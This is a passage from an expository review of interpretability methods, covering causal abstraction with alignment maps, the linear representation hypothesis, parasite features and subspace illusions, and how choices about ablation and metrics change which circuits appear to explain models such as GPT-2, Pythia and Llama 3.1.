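In the proof, the alignment map works as a lookup table. For example, take four inputs and an inner layer with two neurons. The remaining layers output "true" if the second neuron's activation is above 0.5. The first neuron's activation merely differs from input to input.

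| Input | *left* | *right* | Network's answer | Activations | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (1, 1, 0, 0) | true | true | true | 5, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2: (1, 1, 0, 1) | true | false | false | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 3: (0, 1, 0, 0) | false | true | false | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |
| 4: (0, 1, 0, 1) | false | false | true | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

The new coordinates are two copies of the input's number. The first stands for *right*, which is true if that coordinate is 1 or 3 and false if it is 2 or 4. The second is spare, and we leave it unchanged when we swap.

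Suppose input 1 is the base and input 3 is the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (3, 1). No ordinary run produces these coordinates, so we are free to decide which activations they stand for. The coordinates show that *right* comes from input 3, where it is true, and everything else comes from input 1, where *left* is true, so the algorithm's answer is "true". We therefore let (3, 1) stand for the activations (31, 1), which no input produces and which make the network answer "true". We treat the eleven other swaps between different inputs the same way. Each time, we pick a first activation that we haven't used yet, so the map is invertible, and a second activation of 1 or 0 depending on the answer we need, so the match is perfect.

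We could also have matched the same network to an algorithm that stores the value of *a* and does everything else in one step. Replacing *a* in input 1 with its value from input 3 gives (0, 1, 0, 0), for which the correct answer is "false". To match this, we only have to let (3, 1) stand for (31, 0) instead. The two algorithms require different answers for eight of the twelve swaps, yet we can make the network agree with either algorithm on all twelve.

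Sutter and colleagues do this for a whole network, one layer at a time. Their list of inputs may be infinite, but a single activation can take any value on a continuous scale, and there are more such values than entries in an infinite list. This makes it possible to choose coordinates that each identify the input on their own, and it leaves unused activations for every answer a swap might require. The spare neuron in each layer records what happened in earlier layers, including any swaps.

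### What trained maps achieved

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of three kinds. With the identity map, they left the activations unchanged and searched for groups of whole neurons. Their linear maps were the same kind as the rotations in the original work. For non-linear maps, they used reversible networks, which split a vector into two halves, add some function of one half to the other, do the same in the opposite direction, and repeat these steps in further layers. Subtraction undoes each addition, so the map is invertible however complicated the functions are.

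The first experiments used a three-layer perceptron, a plain network like the ones described so far, with sixteen neurons in each layer. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers, and the trained network gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the usual algorithm matched the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. A researcher might have concluded that the network computes *left* and *right* early and no longer uses them by the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence of where the variables are.

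One algorithm, which stores the first object and does the rest in one step, scored about 50% with all three kinds of map, no better than guessing. When Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible map on only 1,000 interventions, it got over 99% of them right. When they used 1,280,000, it did not exceed 55% even on the interventions in its training data. The perceptron still encoded the first object, but it had moved inputs with the same values of *left* and *right* very close together. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for pairs with different values. The reversible map probably had too little capacity to separate so many nearly identical points. In practice, then, an algorithm can fail to fit even with a powerful map, although the reason may be the limits of the map.

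In a more telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm each network would use. The inputs were six objects, and the correct answer was "true" if c = d and at least one of a = b and e = f was also true. There are two natural ways to compute this. The and-or-and algorithm works out "a = b and c = d" and "c = d and e = f", then checks whether at least one of them is true. The and-or algorithm works out "c = d" and "a = b or e = f", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained one network so that its second layer held the variables of the and-or-and algorithm. With linear maps on that layer, the and-or-and algorithm matched perfectly and the and-or algorithm scored about 0.75. They trained another network to use the and-or algorithm, and the and-or-and algorithm scored about 0.65 on it. With the more powerful reversible maps, both algorithms matched both networks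 almost perfectly, so the results did not show which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

These networks had all learned their tasks, but Sutter and colleagues also tested perceptrons with random weights, which cannot do hierarchical equality. With the most complex maps, the usual algorithm still scored over 80% in the first layer. During training, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

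The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Of the four sizes tested, the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With reversible maps on the middle layer, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The match was worse for the two small models after training, perhaps because small models' activations come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes it harder to extract information from them.

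The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues repeated some of these tests with five other copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. One copy never learned the task. Another did learn it, but they found no good match for it even with complex maps. They suspect this was because they had not trained the maps well enough.

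A network that gives wrong answers can score 100%, because every run that counted towards these scores included a swap. In the example with four inputs, only the ordinary runs depend on what the network has learned. Even if the network gave the wrong answer to all four inputs, we could arrange for the twelve swaps between different inputs to come out right. A perfect score on swaps alone is therefore not enough for causal abstraction, which also requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes.

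| Network and algorithm | Can the network do the task? | Score with reversible maps | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained perceptron, usual algorithm | yes | nearly perfect in all layers | almost; the inputs are points on a continuous scale, which don't form a list |
| Trained perceptron, algorithm that stores the first object | yes | about 50% | almost, but training did not find the map |
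| Random perceptron, usual algorithm | no | over 80% in the first layer | no |
| Trained Pythia, 410 million weights | yes | nearly perfect | yes, as far as the model makes no errors and keeps sentences apart |
| Random Pythia, all sizes | no | perfect | no |
| Trained Pythia, 31 and 70 million weights | no | lower than with random weights | no |

### Does a true claim of implementation explain anything?

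Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction "becomes vacuous without assumptions about how models encode information". They describe a dilemma for researchers. If we allow only linear maps, we miss whatever a network stores non-linearly, but if we allow more powerful ones, we have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Probe researchers argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

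The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, because the linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most complex maps scored high throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but admit that they cannot make it formal. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so linear maps may have learned part of the task too. They advise deciding case by case whether there is reason to expect a linear encoding.

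Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and regard it as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, but they keep the broad definition of implementation. On Woodward's view, we want an explanation to let us control a system and say what would have happened if things had been different. An alignment map lets us do both, because it specifies, for every change to one of the algorithm's variables, a change to the network that has the corresponding effect, and we can change one variable while leaving the others as they were. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for this kind of control and compare it to older results, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. People usually welcome those results, even though the results don't restrict the mapping between model and system either.

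Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They think the broad definition provides almost everything we could ask for if we only want to explain a fixed set of answers from one network at one time. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs, or after further training. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she works out *left* and *right* and compares them. We would then expect her to solve it with arrows that point up or down too. This expectation is reasonable only if her own way of processing arrows gives *left* and *right* the correct values, and a map built case by case gives us no reason to think it does. They therefore expect useful explanations to need restrictions on the map, and think the right restrictions may differ between brains and neural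 networks, and between tasks.

The argument from control is weaker than it looks. In the example with four inputs, the map lets us make the network answer "true" by making *right* true. But to build the map, we first had to work out the algorithm's answer and then look for activations that produce it. Someone who knew that the second activation decides the answer could control the network just as well without mentioning *right*. When we ask what the network would have done if *right* had been true, the answer comes entirely from the algorithm.

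Geiger, Harding and Icard are somewhat reassured that these maps are hard to find, and mention that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but for the usual algorithm and for the Pythia models, reversible networks did learn maps that worked on swaps outside the training data. The problem therefore arises with learned maps as well as with the one in the proof. However, Sutter and colleagues concede that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that the match with an untrained Pythia model failed on names that were not in the training sentences.

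Both groups agree that an arbitrary map does not give us a good explanation. But Sutter and colleagues think a claim that a network implements an algorithm is empty until we add an assumption about how the network encodes information. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the claim can be true without such an assumption, and that we need one only when we use the claim to explain something. On their view, if almost every large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, then finding that a particular network implements a particular algorithm is not a discovery. Any interest in the finding has to come from the kind of map the researchers used, which is linear in most published work.

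## Does allowing only linear maps solve the problem?

Most researchers who match networks to algorithms use linear alignment maps, usually rotations. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode properties as directions or linear subspaces of their activations. With this restriction, the proof that any network matches any algorithm no longer works, because it uses a lookup table as its map. The restriction also rules out the map that found *right* in a circuit that never compares c with d. But networks do not encode everything linearly, and even a linear map can find variables that a network does not use.

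### The case for linear maps

The idea draws heavily on work with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". So there is a direction for gender, and moving along it from "king" leads somewhere near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this pattern doesn't always hold. One well-known set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

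There are good reasons to expect networks to represent properties as directions. A layer starts by taking weighted sums of the incoming activations, so a neuron can detect a property in one step if the property lies along a direction. Many networks also rescale their activations between layers, which changes a vector's length more than its direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may make networks more likely to use directions. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and changing the activations along them changes the output as expected.

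In the Pythia experiments, linear maps also did well only after a model had learned the task, as we would expect if the maps find something the model learned in training.

Allowing only linear maps also doesn't limit a network to one property per neuron. A layer with d neurons can fit only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more if they overlap slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of properties can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each property must be readable with a weighted sum.

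### Properties that are not directions

Lee and colleagues use Smith's 2024 distinction between a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks encode some properties as directions, and a strong version, that they encode all properties this way. A general rule against non-linear maps is justified only if something close to the strong version is true.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample to the idea that networks represent everything linearly. They studied small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector after each item. The networks had to read up to nine symbols from a set of thirty and then repeat them in order. Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace, so that swapping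 one subspace would change one symbol. Swapping worked in networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons but never in networks with 48 or 64, although these repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences correctly.

The small networks mark a symbol's position by the size of its vector instead of the direction. They scale each symbol's vector according to its position, then add the vectors. For example, with a single neuron and two positions, where each symbol is +1 or −1, the activation could be the first symbol plus a tenth of the second.

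| Sequence | −1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | +1, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

We can read the first symbol from the sign of the activation. The second symbol's value alternates as the activation rises, so no threshold can identify it. To read it, we have to work out the first symbol, subtract it and look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because we reach each symbol by peeling off the ones before it.

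They tested this account by subtracting one symbol's vector and adding another's, both scaled to the size for that position. The table compares how often the network produced the altered sequence after this edit and after swapping subspaces for single symbols or for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
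| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled vectors | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The search for subspaces failed on the smallest networks that received their own previous output as input, but Csordás and colleagues found that it succeeded on equally small ones that did not. Small size alone therefore does not explain the failure. If they had allowed only linear maps, they would have had no explanation of how the smallest networks do the task.

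Other non-linear findings are less damaging. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums along a spiral. A single direction can't capture a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so a rotation can still isolate it and swap it as a whole.

Sometimes a property becomes linear when we describe it differently. Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, which suggested that the model encoded the board non-linearly. But linear probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. The two descriptions are equivalent once we know whose turn it is. If we write +1 for the mover's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and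 +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a piece is black when the two numbers are equal, which a weighted sum of them cannot show. Researchers who insist on linear probes can therefore keep trying descriptions until one works.

By 2026 the strong version looked unlikely to be true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls it "almost certainly false" for language models, but defends linear methods where they work. Lee and colleagues object that no finding could refute the weak version. It claims only that some properties are linear, so its defenders can say that any non-linear property is not one of them. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

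Lee and colleagues note that the proofs that training favours linear encoding apply to a model's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear encoding in the middle layers. Whether an encoding is linear also depends on the property. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between things that often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing the hypothesis separately for each combination of model, layer, property and dataset. They would also treat whether a weighted sum can read a property and whether the model uses it as separate questions.

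### The subspace illusion

Even when a linear map finds a direction that controls the output, the network may not use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x. Its three inner neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

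With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. We can also swap along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. This changes the sum of their activations from 1 to 5 and leaves the difference between them at 1. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention works perfectly, although it uses one neuron that has no effect on the output and another that never varies with the input.

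Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. As in the Pythia experiments, the task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The variable was the order in which the two people are first mentioned. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in a part of the model that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task. At least three quarters of that part's dimensions have no effect on its output. Swapping along the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the ineffective part of the direction. They repeated the test in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Swapping along a direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means the preference reversed. Without the ineffective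 part, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The suspicious direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had favored measuring the shift in preference because changing an answer might take several components, each contributing only part of the effect.

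Wu and colleagues also argued that the test would reject good directions. In the copying network, they split the third neuron's direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't. Using only the effective part, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even this neuron would count as an illusion. But they didn't rescale the effective part to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, and with the correct length the output is 5. They are still right that a direction the network uses may have an ineffective part, because activations normally vary in directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because after a rotation of the coordinates the "illusory" direction plays the role of the third neuron.

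### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues, who proved the theorem about unrestricted maps, later published a stronger objection to linear maps in *Parasite Features* (2026). Their argument uses two kinds of direction that large networks are likely to have, and it works even if every direction has some effect.

A discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property. Every input with the property lies beyond δ_disc along it, and every other input lies beyond −δ_disc on the opposite side. A steering direction controls some aspect of the output. The network gives one kind of answer beyond a threshold δ_steer along this direction and the other kind beyond −δ_steer. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by joining a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the network does not connect them.

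To see how a linear map can join them, consider what happens when we swap one coordinate. We measure how far the source and the base differ in that coordinate, then change the base's activations accordingly:

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) w.

Here r is the direction along which we read the difference, and w is the direction along which we write the change. In a rotation they are the same. In other invertible linear maps they can differ, as long as r · w = 1. We can therefore read along the discriminative direction d and write along d + λs, where s is the steering direction and λ is a number we choose. (This is the case where d and s are perpendicular. The general formula has a correction for the angle between them.)

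The number λ must be large enough that, when source and base differ in the property, the change carries any state past the threshold. But it must be small enough that slight differences between inputs that agree on the property do not change the answer. Sutter and colleagues show that a suitable λ exists if

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold, ε_spread is the largest difference along d between inputs that agree on the property, and ε_max is the furthest that any state lies along s in either direction. The condition is easy to meet when the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups. It does not require the network to use the property to produce its output.

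### When gender seems to control number

Sutter and colleagues invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model of English doesn't follow this rule. If we add a neuron to such a model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, the model's behavior doesn't change.

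Let g be the new neuron's activation, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Let n be the position along the direction that controls the verb, so that the model outputs "is" when n is below −1 and "are" when n is above 1. Suppose singular subjects have n = −2. We re-describe each state by the coordinates g and n − 2g. This map is linear, and adding 2g to the second coordinate inverts it. We then swap only the first coordinate.

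| Run | New coordinates (g, n − 2g) | Original values (g, n) | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | is |
| "The woman" | 1, −4 | 1, −2 | is |
| "The man", with *gender* from "the woman" | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | are |
| "The woman", with *gender* from "the man" | −1, −4 | −1, −6 | is |

Both swaps give the verb that the invented rule requires. The third row changes n as well as gender, although it seems to change only gender. We keep n − 2g at 0 there, so when g rises by 2, n has to rise by 4. If plural subjects have n = 2, this turns "the man" into "the women".

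Rotations make this harder, because they cannot amplify the difference in gender. Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can still do it if the inputs differ enough along the discriminative direction and vary little within each group. If the gender neuron's activation in the example is −4 or 4 instead of −1 or 1, a direction halfway between g and n is enough. Swapping along it from "the woman" to "the man" adds 4 to both g and n, so n goes from −2 to 2.

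The match fails when nobody intervenes, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman" but the rule requires "are". Researchers who looked only at swaps that change the gender would not notice this failure.

Real models have no such extra neuron, but they do have directions that separate subjects by gender. In a version of Pythia with a billion weights, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the activations and then applies another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. Swapping one of these two strongly shifted the model's choice of verb, even in sentences that were not in the training data. Plain rotations worked less well in Pythia, but in GPT-2 Medium they worked about as well as the more flexible map. At best, they made the odds of the invented rule's verb form about 13 times as high. Restricting maps to rotations therefore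 doesn't rule out parasite features.

### Carrying the one in Llama 3.1

Nobody would seriously propose that rule as an explanation of a language model. Addition is more worrying because the parasite feature there looks like a discovery. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggested that language models might also have a variable for whether there is a 1 to carry.

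Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. If it exists, copying its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map could. By the usual criteria, a researcher might conclude that Llama has the variable and stores it in a way that rotations miss.

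Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map used and had the model add normally. It got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% for the untouched model and an average of 99.12% with random two-dimensional subspaces deleted. If Llama needed this subspace to carry, it should have made many mistakes, because 45% of digit pairs add up to ten or more. The subspace is enough to control the answer, but the model does not seem to need it for addition. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so the small loss is strong evidence but not proof.

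They also trained maps of the same kind to make the carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. This worked in at least 96.6% of cases for every number. Carrying a one never changes a sum by any of these amounts, so those maps must have found parasite features. The equally good result for 10 is therefore not evidence that the map found a real feature.

Sutter and colleagues show the difference with a geometric diagnostic. The map singles out two coordinates, so each state is a point in a plane. They moved inputs to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed. For comparison, they did the same for a feature that models do use, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects. Singular subjects lay in the region where the model outputs a singular verb, and plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. With gender and with the carry, the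 two groups of inputs were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the perpendicular one. Both groups lay in a region where the output stayed the same.

A simple check is therefore to swap both coordinates instead of one. In the worked example, giving "the man" both values from "the woman" produces g = 1 and n = −2, and the verb is still "is". Sutter and colleagues treat right angles as a sign that two directions are unrelated, but the angle alone is less decisive because a parasite feature can also join directions at other angles.

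### Unnatural internal states

Interventions can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on trained models, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

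Unnatural states are often harmless. If the change lies entirely in directions that don't affect later layers, the output stays the same. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate a normally inactive pathway, which may then produce the output the researcher predicted. This happens in the copying network, where natural states have the form (x, 0, x) and the intervention produces (3, 2, 1). The change may also affect behaviour that the researcher isn't testing. Grant and colleagues propose penalising a map during training when it produces states far from natural ones. In a language model with seven billion weights, the penalty brought the states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

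Such a penalty may still let parasite features through. The state g = 1, n = 2 is unusual for a sentence about a man but ordinary for "the women". Sutter and colleagues note that in such cases an intervention can produce a state that occurs naturally in the model, just not from these inputs.

### Which changes of coordinates are safe?

The gender example goes wrong because the coordinate n − 2g mixes two properties. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a general result about mixing. They assume we have already divided a network's internal coordinates into blocks, and that each variable of the algorithm exactly matches one block. They then ask which re-descriptions preserve such a match for every algorithm.

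We may apply any invertible function within a block, and we may reorder the coordinates if we track which block each belongs to. Any other re-description breaks at least one possible match, though it may preserve a particular one. For example, let x and y be blocks that each hold a 0 or a 1, and replace x with a coordinate that is 1 when x and y differ and 0 otherwise. To set x to 0, we now have to copy y into the new coordinate, whereas before we could set one coordinate to a fixed value.

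This result does not depend on linearity. A complicated nonlinear function is safe if it stays within a block, and even a simple subtraction is unsafe if it mixes gender with number. Chalmers's requirement that separate components of an automaton correspond to separate regions may therefore be closer to what we need than linearity is. But the theorem assumes the blocks and the exact match, which are what researchers are trying to find in a trained language model.

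Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on artificial data, using autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. They changed a variable in one network's block and transferred the change to four other networks, where it had nearly the intended effect. They excluded six more networks that reproduced their input too poorly. To match variables to blocks, they used the variables' true values, which is seldom possible with language models.

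A linear map cannot hold a long lookup table or determine whether two values are equal, so requiring linear maps excludes the most extravagant matches. It can also exclude correct ones, as the onion networks show. It still allows matches that read one property and write another, and a high score on interchange interventions does not distinguish these from real features. A researcher with a good linear match still has to show that the network itself connects what the map reads with what it writes.

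## How many different circuits explain the same behaviour?

Circuit claims also depend on linking assumptions, even though a circuit consists of the network's own components and needs no alignment map to re-describe the activations. To test a circuit, a researcher removes all the other components and checks whether the behaviour survives. The linking assumptions are the researcher's decisions about which inputs represent the behaviour, what it means to remove a component, and how much of the behaviour has to survive. Changing these decisions can change the circuit. Even when they are all fixed, thousands of circuits in one small network can pass the same test.

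### The indirect object circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small does the name-completion task from the Pythia experiments, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

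Wang and colleagues searched the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. They worked backwards from the output, replacing one head's contribution at a time and measuring how much the gap between the two names shrank. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer a third group away from "John", and the third group copies the remaining name to the output.

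One of the three criteria for judging the circuit was faithfulness. A circuit is faithful if it does about as well as the whole model when we remove everything outside it. The 26 heads alone produced a gap of 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's.

A faithful circuit can still be an incomplete explanation, because a model may contain redundant parts. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and answers correctly if either of them works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of the mechanism. This omission shows up when we remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, because the model still works even though nothing is left of the explanation. A circuit is therefore complete only if it and the model still perform similarly after we remove any set of the circuit's heads from both.

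When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads in GPT-2 that copy the correct name to the output, the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The third criterion, minimality, requires each head to make a difference, even if only after some other heads are removed, as with the backup heads. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

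The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. The researchers could not try every set of heads, so they searched for sets whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. Removing one such set left the two 3.09 points apart, almost as much as the original gap. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It was more faithful than the final circuit, with a gap only 0.1 from the model's, but its incompleteness was easier to show.

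### What a circuit claim takes for granted

Researchers define a task by a set of example inputs and usually assume that the model handles them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They built each circuit from the most important 5% of the model's connections and scored it on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and the full model gets 1.

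| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other, so the model apparently uses different mechanisms for them. But the mixed examples produced a single circuit that does well on both. Fifteen percent of its connections also occurred in the addition circuit alone, and 55% in the box circuit alone. So a high score is not evidence that a circuit is one mechanism rather than two.

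The same problem arises within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of the same sentences. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7, neither did. They suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

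To remove a component, researchers overwrite its activation with another value, so they must also choose that value. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Wang and colleagues used the mean over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information that varies among those sentences but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Other researchers use the component's activation on a single different input.

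Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show why this matters with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Overwriting this connection with its value on another input changes nothing, so by that test it is not part of the circuit, but overwriting it with zeros removes the positions and makes the network fail, so by that test it is. Even though we know the program, what counts as the circuit depends on which replacement value we choose.

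A badly chosen replacement can even carry the information that the circuit is supposed to supply. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) searched flyvis, a neural network modelled on the fly's visual system, for connections that are enough to report which way a pattern moves. When he replaced the other connections' signals with their averages over the same film, a handful of connections seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 searches. But only three of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part that reads out the motion. The averages had carried information about the film around the supposed circuit. When he used zeros, no set of up to 60 connections was enough in any of the ten networks he tested.

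Researchers also choose how to measure the output. Comparing the model's scores for two names shows whether a circuit favours "Mary" over "John", but not why the model outputs a name at all. GPT-2 gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so this measure misses much of the model's behaviour.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both. If we average the gaps first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first on the same circuit, the score rose substantially, and on a few sentences it reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit didn't match the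 model on many individual sentences, even though it did on average.

The result also depends on the cut-off. Researchers commonly add the highest-ranked connections until the circuit reaches a target, usually at least 80% of the model's performance, but no property of the network determines that number. Dhawan counted a set of cell types as sufficient if at least six of eight kinds of motion-sensitive cell kept their preferred direction. Six of the ten networks he examined most closely had such a set. When he also required each cell's response to stay within a factor of two of its normal strength, only two of the six sets still passed.

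Finally, a circuit depends on what we count as a part. The 26 heads, each at particular word positions, make up 1.1% of all head-position combinations in GPT-2. This figure excludes the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, which Wang and colleagues left in place. The model cannot do the task if we remove all of these layers except the first.

The original score of 87% also came from removing whole heads, although the proposed circuit was made up of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed individual connections, and kept to the word positions specified in the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

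The GPT-2 work is now mainly of historical interest because the model is tiny by present standards. But the results for Llama and flyvis show the same dependence on these choices.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes experiments that test whether the ambiguity disappears once researchers agree on all these choices. The networks were small enough for the researchers to try every candidate circuit. They examined both "what-then-where", the strategy behind distributed alignment search, and "where-then-what", the strategy Wang and colleagues used. In "where-then-what", researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its components compute.

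The main example is a network with two inner layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each of its neurons. They accepted an interpretation if the operations agreed with the neurons' activations. An even smaller network, with inputs a and b, shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Its two inner neurons compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 0.5), and its output is three times the first minus four times the second.

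| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

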